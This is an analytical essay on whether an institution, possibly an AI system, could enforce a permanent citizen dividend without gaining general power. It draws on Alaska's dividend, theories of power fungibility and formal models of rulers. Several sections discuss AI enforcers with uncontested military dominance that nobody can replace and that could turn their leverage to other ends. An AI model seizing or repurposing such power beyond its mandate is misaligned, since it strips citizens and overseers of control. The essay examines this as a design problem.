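# Can the power to enforce one payment be confined to that purpose?

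## What a guardian of one payment would have to do

A permanent dividend is a regular cash payment to every citizen, for life, with no test of work or need. Alaska has run a small version since 1982, paying its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth. Interest in much larger dividends has grown with the prospect of transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people and so automate all human labour. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) work out what would happen to incomes in an economy with such AI.

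The argument starts from the distribution of ownership. Everybody has one brain, so the ability to earn a wage is spread fairly evenly across a population, while capital accumulates and passes to heirs. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 in the United States for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Production in the model needs physical capital, including computers and robots, and instructions for that capital, which can come from people or from AI. Once AI can supply all the instructions and keeps growing more plentiful, hardware limits production, and its owners' share of national income rises towards 100%. Wages then no longer distribute income to most people. A payment that replaces them has to come out of capital, either as a basic income funded by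 capital taxes or as "universal basic capital", where each citizen owns a stake and receives the returns.

### Why recipients would fear a later government

A legislature that creates a dividend cannot stop a later one from cutting it, and Alaska's dividend has already been cut. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. A later statute required the state to take 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five years, move half of that into a dividend account, and divide it among eligible residents. In 2016 the legislature appropriated an estimated $1.362 billion on this basis. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, and each resident received $1,022. One sitting and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled against them. Its opinion, in FindLaw's *Wielechowski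 v. State of Alaska*, relies on a distinction that matters for any dividend fund: the constitution protects the fund's principal, but the income is ordinary state revenue, which lawmakers must appropriate each year and a governor can veto.

Alaska lawmakers now set the dividend themselves. For 2026 they chose $1,000, plus $200 of energy relief. The statutory formula, which they had not followed in years, would have produced roughly $3,800, the Miami Herald reported. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's budget record shows a line of $992.4 million, for dividends of about $1,500 each, replaced by one of $674.1 million for dividends of $1,000. In *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns for the full dividend, puts this year's total shortfall at about $1.8 billion and calls it the largest single source of revenue for the state's budget.

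Alaska's dividend has eroded, but it still exists. The state has paid it for more than four decades, and according to Fortune (2026) payments peaked at over $3,200 as recently as 2022. The erosion happened in a democracy where almost every voter receives the money and people also have wages to fall back on. People without wages would have a much stronger reason to defend a dividend at the polls, but perhaps less leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how states now need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the security forces, and run the legal system. AI could supply all three. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which gets its income from oil or minerals and depends little on what its people earn. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that lawmakers should tax AI while governments still have a reason to care. Doing so would put a law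 in place, but a government that later stopped needing its citizens could repeal it.

Political economists call this a commitment problem: both sides would accept a deal today, but one of them will later gain by breaking it, and nothing prevents that. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) applies the idea to redistribution, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The threat of revolt that wins concessions from the rich soon passes, and promises made under it then lose their credibility. The concessions last if they become institutions, such as the vote, social rights in a constitution, or spending that rises automatically in a slump. On this account the welfare state is "a commitment technology", but it works only while somebody with leverage supports the institutions. A guarantee in the strict sense requires more than a statute or a constitutional clause, because the payment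 must continue even when the government of the day has decided to stop it.

### An AI system as enforcer of the bargain

AI systems built for the purpose could supply that missing leverage. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a new kind of contract that could become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human. Parties with serious disagreements could jointly design AI systems with goals that serve them all, and give those systems the means to enforce the compromise, including "appropriate military capabilities". Neither side would have to trust the other's future conduct, because the enforcer would belong to neither.

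Finnveden and colleagues offer this idea as speculation, and their wider argument is about what is feasible, not a prediction that anyone will do it. The idea also depends on making sure that an advanced AI system has the goals its makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to do. They think people could solve this problem well enough given time and effort. To keep the goals from drifting afterwards, they suggest restarting systems often from a tested state, having several copies judge the same question, and letting unchanged copies supervise those that have learned more. One of their sample goals is quite narrow, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Enforcing a dividend would be a goal of the same form. The owners of automated industry might agree to pay the dividend for ever in return for secure title to the rest, and an AI system would hold both sides to the terms.

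Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how an AGI could enforce a whole constitution. The constitution's makers train the AGI to understand the text and to have the goal of enforcing it. They either let the AGI run the country or build every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when in doubt. They store copies of the AGI in many places and from time to time reload the original to check that its successors still follow the constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all the military and police AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty.

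A guardian is a person, body or AI system charged with making sure that a payment goes out, even against the government's will. Its designers must also decide who may release the government from the debt. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as a democratic vote. If a vote can end a dividend, a government that wants to end it will try to win or stage one. Without that exception, the guardian would have to resist the citizens as well as their rulers.

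### Holding the money, controlling assets, using force

Enforcement power is the ability to make a payment happen by holding the funds, taking assets, or imposing losses on whoever blocks it. How much power a guardian needs depends on how a resisting government can respond.

The mildest arrangement seems to be for the guardian to hold a fund and pay citizens from it. Alaska's fund holds $91 billion, about $150,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 recipients reported in the state's announcement, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), but its managers have no power to pay anyone because the transfer requires a yearly appropriation. A guardian would therefore need to control the release of the money as well as hold it. It would also have to keep the assets where the government could not seize them, and pay recipients through banks that the government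 could not order to refuse the transfers. Keeping the assets abroad would help protect them from seizure, but would make the arrangement dependent on the foreign government.

Even then, the government can easily leave the dividend alone and tax it back. Keithley cites the economist Matthew Berman, who calls Alaska's dividend cut a tax, and a special tax on the dividend is likewise a cut. Inflation has the same effect if the sum is fixed in dollars, as does a new charge for schooling that used to be free. A guardian that ignores such changes protects little more than the deposit itself. To resist them, it has to judge which taxes, prices and fees amount to repealing the dividend, which involves it deeply in ordinary government.

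A guardian would not need a stock of cash if it controlled the assets that yield the money. Several current proposals would fund payments from assets, though none includes a guardian in the sense above. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay them the returns. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* quotes this proposal. In June 2026, the US senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent yearly dividend from the resulting fund could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000.

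That is a supplement to wages. To pay $20,000 each at the same rate, the fund would have to be about twenty times larger, some $140 trillion. Economic growth would make that sum easier to raise, but the fund would still need the same share of the country's capital. If nearly all income comes from capital, as Growiec and colleagues expect, a dividend worth a quarter of national income would require the returns on about a quarter of that capital, or more if the fund reinvests part of what it earns. A guardian that owned those assets outright would be the country's largest owner of capital. The government could still tax its profits, strip its shares of their votes, or nationalise its assets. The guardian's one strong defence would be to stop production, and this threat would grow stronger as the country came to depend more on data centres and robots.

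If a government will not respect title at all, the guardian is left with force. It can take what the government owes, or it can threaten a loss and hope never to inflict it. A threat works if the loss, multiplied by the chance that the guardian carries it out, exceeds what the government gains by stopping the payment. If a government could keep Alaska's $1.8 billion and put the chance of punishment at one in ten, it would give way only to a threatened loss of more than $18 billion. The larger the payment, the larger the loss the guardian must be able to threaten. The government might also attack first, so even if the payment is small, the guardian needs enough strength to withstand the government's forces. In the case that Finnveden and colleagues analyse most closely, the enforcing institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. To keep it, they think, the institution would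 have to control access to weapons that could threaten it, prevent anyone from leaving its reach to build a rival, and perhaps restrict some ideas. They say the minimum needed is hard to guess.

MacAskill's version needs no separate army, since the state's own machines would be loyal to the text. A weaker arrangement could protect a dividend. Soldiers and police, human or mechanical, would refuse any order to interfere with the payment and otherwise obey the government. That might be enough if the payments continue until somebody stops them. It would not help in Alaska, where the legislature has to approve the money each time, because refusing to interfere cannot make legislators pass an appropriation.

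### Three questions that run together

The power of such a guardian raises at least three separate questions, though people who debate it tend to treat them as a single worry. Evidence on one question can leave the others open.

How much power a guarantee needs depends on the instrument, the size of the payment, the strength of the government, and whether the payment continues by default. A guardian that only has to stop others from interfering with a self-running fund needs far less power than one that must make an unwilling treasury pay every year.

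Whether that power could serve other ends depends on its fungibility, which is how easily the holder of power gained for one use can turn it to another, and its scope, which is the range of matters over which the holder can change what others do. The Sanders bill is an unusually clear example. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives two reasons for the fund, returning money to the public and giving the public control over the companies. The same shares would serve both purposes. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund's seven commissioners are directed to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. This wider use is deliberate and open, but a guardian whose only task was the dividend would still hold the same votes. The problem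 is an old one where force is concerned. Its best-known statement, by the political scientist Barry Weingast, is that a state strong enough to protect property is strong enough to confiscate it.

Whether the guardian would use the power in that way is a separate question, which depends on its aims, on who can punish it, and on two features of its office, its mandate and its discretion. The mandate is the written statement of what the guardian may do and for what end. Discretion is its freedom to choose when to act, against whom, and whether to hold back. Discretion is hard to remove because a repeal can be disguised, so somebody has to decide whether a new tax counts as a breach. *AGI and Lock-in* lends little support to optimism here, because its argument for a lasting institution assumes both dominance and faithful AI, and the dominance would remain even if the AI were not faithful.

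People who want such a guarantee without a general ruler have three options. A capability limit makes the guardian unable to do certain things, whatever its goals. A narrow mandate permits it to act only for the payment, and depends on someone else being able to enforce those terms. A self-restraint commitment is a promise, or a built-in disposition, not to use power the guardian has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a quiet enforcer, which stays in the background unless someone breaks the rule, relies on such a disposition. Capability limits offer the firmest protection against misuse, but they also conflict most directly with the guardian's job, since a guardian too weak to coerce the government over anything else may be too weak to coerce it over the dividend.

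## Does power convert from one use to another as money does?

A guardian that can make a government pay a dividend has some means of doing so, such as a fund, a share of industry or an army, and might use the same means to get other things. If power is like money, anyone who has enough of it for one purpose can use it for another. But if each kind of power works only for a particular purpose, a guardian could be unbeatable on the dividend and weak on everything else. Theorists have argued about this since at least the 1930s, usually in relation to states.

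### Energy and currency

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that social science should treat power as physics treats energy, as one thing that takes many forms, such as wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence over opinion. He thought that no form was the source of the rest and that each could change into others. Wealth can come from conquest or from a popular following, and it can pay for both. If this is right, a rule that limits only one form of power gives incomplete protection. A guardian without weapons could build up wealth or a following and acquire weapons later. The comparison does not establish how much power is lost in conversion. An engine turns only part of its heat into motion, and converting one form of power into another might also involve very heavy losses.

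In the 1960s the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the political scientist Karl Deutsch made a stronger claim, that power is the currency of politics. David Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) describes their view at length in order to attack it. On their account, people in the simplest political systems barter, as when a household supports a ruler in exchange for a particular decision. In a more developed state, citizens give the government general loyalty, and the government takes on general responsibility, including for decisions its supporters never asked for. Parsons compared leaders to bankers, who lend out deposits and cannot repay everyone at once if confidence fails. Both men compared force to the gold that once backed paper money, a reserve for use in a crisis. On this view, when citizens support a guardian for the sake of their dividend, the guardian can use that support for purposes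 they did not choose.

### Power over whom, and over what

Baldwin's objection starts from a definition by the political scientist Robert Dahl: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would otherwise not do. On this definition, power is a relation between at least two parties. A tank or a fortune is a resource that may or may not produce such a relation. The statement "the guardian has power" is therefore incomplete. In *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), Baldwin pointed out to colleagues who studied international politics that Dahl regarded such statements as close to meaningless unless they specify what part of B's behaviour A can change.

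A later survey, Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*, lists several dimensions of power besides scope. Domain is the set of people or states that A can affect, and weight is the probability that A succeeds. Costs include both what A gives up to exert influence and what B loses by giving in. Power can increase on one dimension while decreasing on another. Japan may have more influence over economic questions than over military ones, and the reverse may be true of North Korea.

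Money also has a scope and a domain, but they are so wide that people forget about them. Money does not ordinarily buy atomic bombs or certain kinds of friendship, and an American quarter is no use in a French vending machine. Baldwin attributed money's wide reach to a standard of value. In an economy with 500,000 goods and no money, each good would need 499,999 prices, one in terms of every other good. To avoid this, people agree to price everything in terms of one good, and only then can that good, or a token for it, serve as a general means of payment. Politics has no such unit, so nobody can say how many votes in a legislature a warship is worth or exchange one for the other at a known rate. Baldwin therefore argued that describing power as money that merely lacks a unit of measurement amounts to describing an economy without money.

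Baldwin thought Parsons and Deutsch had mistaken barter for currency. Swapping a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of miscellaneous goods is a large, vague trade, but it involves no money. Exchanging loyalty for responsible government is the same kind of trade. Baldwin also rejected the comparison of force with gold. Gold has value because people will accept it, and its role has changed with monetary systems. In 1971, it was illegal to pay a debt in gold in the United States. The usefulness of force likewise depends on the attitudes of the people it is meant to influence.

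In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin added cases in which a resource loses its value, or does harm, when its owner uses it for another purpose. Although the owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, the owner of a nuclear deterrent cannot exchange it for leadership of the Third World. Nuclear-armed bombers help to deter an attack but may have been irrelevant to a short-notice rescue of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

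These examples count against measuring a guardian's power by adding up its resources. They give less reassurance that a particular resource can't be put to other uses. The mayoral candidate needs people to vote willingly, but a guardian that wanted a law repealed would only need to frighten enough legislators. Baldwin also accepted that some resources are more widely useful than others, and expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to be useful in most situations. A guardian would acquire such a reputation by doing its job, because once it had forced a government to resume payment, every later demand would come from a body that had already carried out a threat.

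### Can force buy anything except victory?

Robert Art, another political scientist, argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military power has effects well beyond war, in two ways. The first is spillover, in which strength in one matter changes conditions in another. During the Cold War, American protection allowed Western Europe and Japan to open their economies with less fear that a neighbour's growing wealth would become a military threat. The second is a bargaining link, in which a state gives or withholds help in a matter where it is strong to get its way in one where it is weaker. A commentary from CNAS (2012), a Washington think tank, illustrates Art's argument with Saudi Arabia, where the United States protected the ruling family and received economic benefits in return.

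Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). According to War on the Rocks, Baldwin held that force is fungible but highly contextual, so the two seem to have differed more over degree than principle.

Art and Baldwin disagreed more sharply about whether power becomes more fungible as its holder gets more of it. Art, like the theorist Kenneth Waltz, suggested that it does. Baldwin thought this was confused, because a rich person can buy more things than a poor person but each dollar is no more convertible. Baldwin seems right about the word "fungible", but his point gives little comfort to people who have to live with a guardian. The total reach of the guardian's resources matters to them, however convertible each unit is, and Baldwin himself accepted that a holder with more resources can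 influence more people on more issues.

A guardian's strength would spill over into other matters whatever the guardian wanted. If it could hold off the national army to protect the payments, generals planning a coup and a neighbouring state planning an invasion would have to take it into account. Investors would prefer assets it protected, and ministers would try to guess its views before drafting a budget. Baldwin's survey gives the civilian example of the US Federal Reserve, which raises interest rates to affect the American economy but also has unintended effects around the world. A promise of self-restraint cannot remove effects like these, because they don't depend on any act the guardian could refrain from.

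For a bargaining link, the guardian must also want something besides the payment, and the government must believe the threat. The government would probably believe that a guardian built to protect the dividend will fight over the dividend, but it might doubt that the guardian would shut down power stations over a school curriculum. In his earlier essay, Baldwin also asked whether an actor that tries to influence many matters loses influence on each. If so, a guardian has a reason to save its threats for the payment.

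Leniency would be easier to trade. The guardian could overlook a missed payment, or a new tax on the dividend, in return for an unrelated favour. Both would gain at the expense of the recipients, who are not party to the bargain. The guardian can make this trade only if it has the discretion to waive a breach.

How much states gain by these routes is disputed. In *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (2013), Daniel Drezner looked for economic returns from military dominance along three paths. The first, according to a summary on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, is that private capital moves to the strongest military power because it is safest there. Drezner found little evidence for this. The second is that other governments grant such a power economic favours, and the evidence for this was stronger in periods with two superpowers than in periods with one.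 The third, that a dominant state supplies order from which everyone gains, had the strongest evidence, but military strength played only a supporting part in it. A reply summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative argues that military dominance has clear benefits, including foreign investment, a reserve currency and bargaining leverage.

Most of this evidence concerns one state among many, and a guardian inside a single country faces different conditions. The finding about superpowers is the most suggestive here, because a protector appears to get more in return when the people it protects have somebody to fear. Citizens who live on a dividend that their government wants to abolish would have such a fear, so their guardian could ask a lot of them.

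Brendan Cooley, in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Power* (2020), explains why such disputes are hard to settle with data. Governments adjust their policies to what stronger ones could do to them, often before anyone makes a threat. To detect power in Dahl's sense, a researcher must work out what the weaker government would have done otherwise. Citizens checking whether a guardian had stayed within its mandate would have the same difficulty, because the guardian might have exceeded it without issuing a demand.

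Time makes conversion easier. Drezner (2019) observes in *Power* that an actor in a crisis has to use the resources it already has, while over a longer period it can turn ideas or wealth into arms and institutions. Baldwin agreed that time makes power more liquid. His example of the bombers and the *Pueblo* depends on short notice, and a permanent guardian would rarely have so little time. Other failures have nothing to do with time. The candidate in New Haven, for example, would lose however long the campaign lasted.

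### Blocked exchanges

Some of the limits on what money can buy are deliberate. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, such as medical care by need and public office by qualification. He called a good dominant if the people who have it can get many other goods merely because they have it. He worried less about unequal wealth than about money being able to buy everything else, and he listed "blocked exchanges", things that people may not buy or sell, including human beings, votes, court verdicts, public offices and exemption from military service. During the American Civil War, the 1863 draft law let a man pay $300 to avoid service. Riots followed, and Congress soon withdrew the option from most men.

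Walzer drew up a parallel list for political power: officials may not enslave people, sell favours or decide whom citizens marry. These lists are the best evidence that low convertibility can be created deliberately as well as arise by accident. Rich people have lived in democracies for generations without being able to buy votes openly. People still get around these limits, through bribes and campaign donations for example, but the limits make conversion harder.

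A constitution could add one more blocked exchange, forbidding a guardian to trade its hold over the dividend for anything else, but somebody would have to enforce it. When a rich citizen bribes a judge, the state sends the police. A guardian exists to prevail over the state on one matter, and if the strength it needs for that would also defeat the police, the state cannot enforce the block. Walzer saw the same difficulty with political power in general. It guards the boundaries between all the other goods and is also the good most likely to overrun them, so a society has to both sustain and restrain it, which it does by dividing it.

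Some limits hold without a stronger power to enforce them. A French vending machine rejects an American quarter because the coin does not fit. Other limits hold because many people refuse to cooperate. In *Money and Power*, Baldwin suggested that the narrowness of official authority may be an important safeguard of limited government. People obey a police badge only on certain matters and in certain places, whereas party membership in a totalitarian state carries authority in homes, in shops and on the street. If a guardian depended on soldiers, clerks and engineers who obeyed only its orders about the dividend, their refusal to obey other orders would limit its power. Machines loyal to a constitutional text, of the sort MacAskill describes, could limit it in the same way. A guardian would not face this limit if its own machines did all the work and obeyed its every order.

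### Measuring leverage from trade

In a 1945 book, the economist Albert Hirschman proposed a way to measure one kind of power. The influence that country A gains over country B through trade depends on how much B would lose if the trade stopped. *Power Analysis and World Politics* recommends the book as the best account of trade and dependence. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, turned Hirschman's idea into a measure covering most of the world.

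For two countries, *i* and *n*, the measure is:

Power of *i* over *n* = the sum, over all types of goods *k*, of (*n*'s dependence on *i* for *k* − *i*'s dependence on *n* for *k*) ÷ θ of *k*

Dependence is the value of those goods as a share of the country's total imports. The divisor θ is the trade elasticity, which is high if buyers can easily switch to another supplier. Suppose computer chips from a partner make up 20 per cent of one country's imports, with an elasticity of 2. Clothing from that country makes up 20 per cent of the partner's imports, with an elasticity of 10. The chip exporter has power of 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 over the clothing exporter, because clothes are easier to find elsewhere.

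The formula comes from a simple bargaining model. Countries place their orders, and then a dispute may break out. Either government can pay a fixed cost to open negotiations and threaten to withhold a good, and the other can threaten to retaliate. They settle with a concession from the weaker side, and neither cuts off trade. Leverage differs from money in a way that Baldwin's comparison does not bring out, because a successful threat does not use up the means of making it. A guardian could not use all of its strength for other demands, since the dividend needs continuous protection, but it could repeatedly use any slack, the part of the threat that the payment does not need.

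The model cannot show that trade leverage converts, because it treats the concession as a transfer that both governments value and so assumes a general means of payment whose existence Baldwin denied. The evidence has to come from the data. Liu and Yang combined trade records for about 200 countries with a database that computers compile from news reports, and counted 6.7 million dealings between pairs of governments from 2001 to 2021, such as ministerial talks, appeals for cooperation and offers to accept mediation. (Their introduction gives 19 million, but the lower figure fits their average of about 14 a year for each pair.) Their main test excludes violent events and compares each pair of countries with itself over time, allowing for worldwide trends, total trade and the difference in economic size.

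When the imbalance of power within a pair of countries rose by one standard deviation, a typical change, dealings between the two governments rose by 38.4 per cent the following year, or by 18.8 per cent when measured against the median pair. To check that diplomacy was not causing the trade, Liu and Yang predicted each country's dependence from what it imported before 2000 and how its suppliers' exports to everyone else later grew. The result held, and the effect was larger for goods that are hard to replace.

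Most of the dealings had nothing to do with trade. In 2011, for example, after Japan and Thailand had become more unequal in trade power, Thailand's prime minister asked Japan to grant a visa to her exiled brother. Across the sample, contacts increased on both economic and non-economic subjects. Leverage from trade therefore seems to extend to other matters, as Art would expect. But an increase in talks does not show that concessions increased too. Liu and Yang say they cannot assess what the talks achieved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

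They also compared their measure with other sources of influence, including economic size, income per person, military spending, foreign aid and lending to governments. The correlations were positive but often weak. This fits Baldwin better than Russell, because if one form of power converted easily into another, countries strong in one would tend to be strong in the others. Some countries, though, may hold a resource they could convert and choose not to.

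Governments also try to escape leverage. Liu and Yang studied close elections that brought in a new government and soured relations with another country. Over the following years, the other country shifted its trade to gain power over the first, mainly by importing less from it. A government facing a guardian that owned the data centres would presumably look for other computing power in the same way. If the guardian's hold over the dividend depended on the lack of alternatives, the guardian would then have a reason to obstruct those alternatives, and its task would extend into industrial policy.

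### Which resources convert most easily

Convertibility here means how many different things a holder can get with a resource, how quickly, and with how little help from anyone who might refuse. **Money** comes first because it has a standard unit, divides into any amount, and lets its holder deal with strangers. Its holder still needs willing sellers and banks that will process the payment. Money is convertible for the guardian only if the guardian can choose whom to pay. If a large fund can only send equal sums to every citizen, its keeper cannot spend the money on anything else.

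**Productive assets** come next. They yield money, and their owner can vote the shares, sell the assets or threaten to stop production. Selling assets takes longer than spending money, and an owner of a quarter of a country's capital could hardly find buyers for all of it. Whom the owner can threaten depends on who needs the output and what they could use instead. The owner of a copper mine could pressure a few industries, while the owner of data centres that run most of the economy could pressure nearly everyone. A guardian that owned those data centres might get more by threatening to switch them off than by spending what they earn.

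**General force** is harder to convert as long as others can resist it. Almost anybody will give something up to avoid harm, but threats provoke resistance, someone has to check that the victims comply, and fear is a poor way to obtain inventive work or loyalty. Drezner's estimate that the economic returns are modest is consistent with this. The ranking reverses if nobody can resist, because force can then take money and assets outright, without an exchange rate or a willing seller. Whoever holds the force can use it directly and also exchange what they have taken. The enforcing institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would be in that position, because it would have uncontested military and economic dominance.

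**Specialised tools** are the hardest to convert to other uses. Missiles that can shoot down aircraft over a data centre cannot occupy a city, and software that releases a fixed sum to a fixed list of people cannot buy anything. But a narrow function can still give its holder wide leverage if the holder can withhold it, as governments showed when they imposed sanctions by cutting banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange payments. A guardian that could suspend the dividend would have power over everyone who lived on it, and people without wages would have no close substitute for it. If the mechanism pays on a fixed date and the guardian cannot stop it, the guardian cannot threaten to withhold payment, whether to win concessions or to respond to a government that taxes the dividend back.

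## Models of an enforcer that could turn on those it protects

A guardian with more leverage than it needs resembles a state that protects property and could also confiscate it. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argued that the solution is limited government, meaning institutions that give the state reasons to keep its promises. He gave federalism, which divides power among several governments, much of the credit for limited government in England and the United States. A guardian strong enough to overrule the national government would have no rival powers to limit it unless its designers created them. Several formal models examine this harder case, in which one party holds all the force and the others can only stop cooperating.

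### A ruler whom nobody can punish

In *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, Aldashev and Zanarone (2014) treat the state as an agreement about force that lasts only while each party does better by keeping it. In their model, an employer hires a worker in a territory where only a ruler has the means to coerce others. The worker would need at least C to make up for the effort the job takes, and the job brings the employer a larger sum, V. The worker will do the job only if he expects the employer to pay him and the ruler to let him keep the pay.

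In every period, the employer first pays the ruler a lump-sum tax or receives a subsidy from him. The worker decides whether to work, and the employer decides whether to pay him. The ruler then collects income tax. He can take more than the agreed rate, but only up to a share ψ of each income, because the others can move the rest out of his reach. He can also punish the employer or the worker. Seizing money requires almost no resources, since he can rob unarmed people by detaining them briefly, but serious punishment requires soldiers and prisons.

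Under the agreement, the ruler punishes an employer who withholds wages. If he fails to do so, or takes more than the agreed tax, the other two cannot retaliate by force. They stop cooperating for good, and he loses the income their work would have produced. He keeps the agreement if two conditions hold. In the simplest case, where he already taxes the employer to the limit and leaves wages untaxed, they are:

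No seizure: ψ × C ≤ (V − C) ÷ r

Enforcement: cost of punishing a defaulting employer ≤ (V − C) ÷ r

Here r is the rate at which the ruler discounts the future. The left side of each condition is what he gains today by cheating, and the right side is the present value of all later surplus. Poor courts raise the cost of enforcement, because a ruler who seldom hears about unpaid wages has to punish more harshly when he does.

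Suppose the work costs 80 and produces 100, and the ruler can reach half of any income. Seizing the wages would bring him 40. Cooperation produces a surplus of 20 a year, worth 200 to him at a discount rate of 10 per cent, so he leaves the wages alone. A ruler who expected to lose power soon might discount the future at more than 50 per cent, and he would then seize the wages.

The arrangement that is easiest to sustain gives the ruler the whole surplus in return for his good behaviour, and the employer and the worker only break even. If the agreed taxes are lower, more is left for him to seize, so he is more tempted to do so.

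In the published version of the paper, Aldashev and Zanarone (2017) conclude that a ruler who grows stronger is less tempted to neglect enforcement but more tempted to expropriate. Their evidence from developing countries suggests that better enforcement helps people only if something else constrains whoever controls it. In the 2014 version, which covers up to 69 former colonies, better courts were associated with more foreign investment and higher incomes only where institutions constrained the executive. In the later version, they find that faster courts harm development where political power is relatively unconstrained.

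For a dividend, the government takes the employer's place, the citizens take the worker's, and the guardian takes the ruler's. Two of the model's assumptions then fail. A government with an army is not harmless, so punishing it would be far harder for the guardian than jailing an employer is for the ruler. More seriously, the citizens would have no work to withhold. The ruler behaves well because he wants the surplus that other people's work creates, but an economy run by AI would produce its surplus whether or not the citizens cooperated. The right side of both conditions would therefore be zero, and a self-interested guardian would have no reason to protect the dividend or to refrain from taking it. The guardian would have to want the payment for its own sake, and its restraint in other matters would depend on its aims, because it would have no bargain to keep.

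### Too weak and too strong

Weakening an enforcer can harm the people who rely on it. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, describes a ruler who taxes citizens for his own consumption but also pays for public goods, such as roads and courts, that make their work more productive. In the model, the state's strength is the highest tax rate that citizens cannot profitably evade. Output is zero if that rate is zero, because the ruler cannot recover the cost of public goods and so provides none. It is also zero if the rate is 100 per cent, because citizens stop investing.

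The rate that maximises output is α ÷ (φ(1 − α) + α), where α is the weight of public goods in production and φ measures how quickly the returns to public spending diminish. If α is one third and φ is 2, values chosen here only for illustration, output is highest at a rate of 20 per cent. The ruler would prefer 33 per cent and the citizens about 17. Everyone in this economy wants a state of intermediate strength, but they disagree about how strong.

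Acemoglu then lets citizens replace the ruler, though how hard this is varies from year to year. Higher taxes make his removal more likely. A ruler invests little if he is too easy to remove, and taxes too much if he is too hard to remove. The best outcome is what Acemoglu calls a consensually strong state, where citizens could easily remove the ruler but tolerate high taxes as long as he spends enough of the money on public goods. This requires patience and trust on both sides, and he thinks it describes rich democracies best.

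A guardian that nobody can replace could not be part of such an arrangement, and a vote to replace one would be as open to manipulation as a vote to end the dividend. Acemoglu's warning about weakness also applies differently here. His weak ruler neglects public goods because he will not profit from them. An AI guardian that wanted the payment made would need no share of the proceeds, and if it were weak, it would lose to the government.

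The order in which a state acquires strength and limits may matter too. D’Arcy and Nistotskaya (2013), in *Credible Enforcement before Credible Commitment*, argue that a state becomes strong by learning to monitor and punish people who would rather not submit to it, and that it never becomes strong if those people can limit it first. Sweden's state had extensive powers before it allowed popular elections, while Ireland's was still weak when it became democratic. For a guardian, this suggests giving it power first and limiting it later. That order is dangerous if nobody can replace the guardian, because it would have to accept the limits voluntarily. The designers of an AI system might avoid this problem by building in strength and limits together, provided that the limits worked the first time.

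### When a strong army stays loyal

Machiavelli warned princes that a skilled mercenary captain would seek his own greatness and an unskilled one would ruin them. Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma. Coups accounted for more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) disputes the usual conclusion that a country in danger must fear the strong army it needs. A general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies, so the more dangerous they are, the less a coup is worth to him.

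In their model a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. If he stays loyal, his position is worth b to him. If he attempts a coup, he pays a cost c for a chance to rule, which is worth 1. Whoever is then in charge must defeat an outside threat of size T, and gets nothing if he fails. Let S be the army's strength, which is its resources multiplied by the general's skill. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability S ÷ (S + 1), and the army defeats the outside threat with probability S ÷ (S + T). The general stays loyal if:

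T ≥ (S ÷ c) × [S ÷ (S + 1) − (b + c)]

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with b = 0.25 and c = 0.30. With those values, an army four times as strong as the guards stays loyal if the outside threat is at least 3.3, and one eight times as strong requires a threat of about 9. A strong army is still dangerous in this model, but a serious outside threat can offset the danger.

A ruler who knows the size of the threat never suffers a coup, because she limits the general's resources to a level at which he stays loyal, even if that is too little to win the war. When the general knows more about the threat than she does, preparing for a large threat gives him the means for a coup, and he has little to fear afterwards if the threat turns out to be small. Preparing for a small threat keeps him loyal, but he may lose if the threat is large. Saddam Hussein was able to relax his controls on the Iraqi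 army during the war with Iran, when the army was fighting for the state's survival. Muammar Qaddafi, who faced only moderate threats for most of his rule, kept Libya's army weak.

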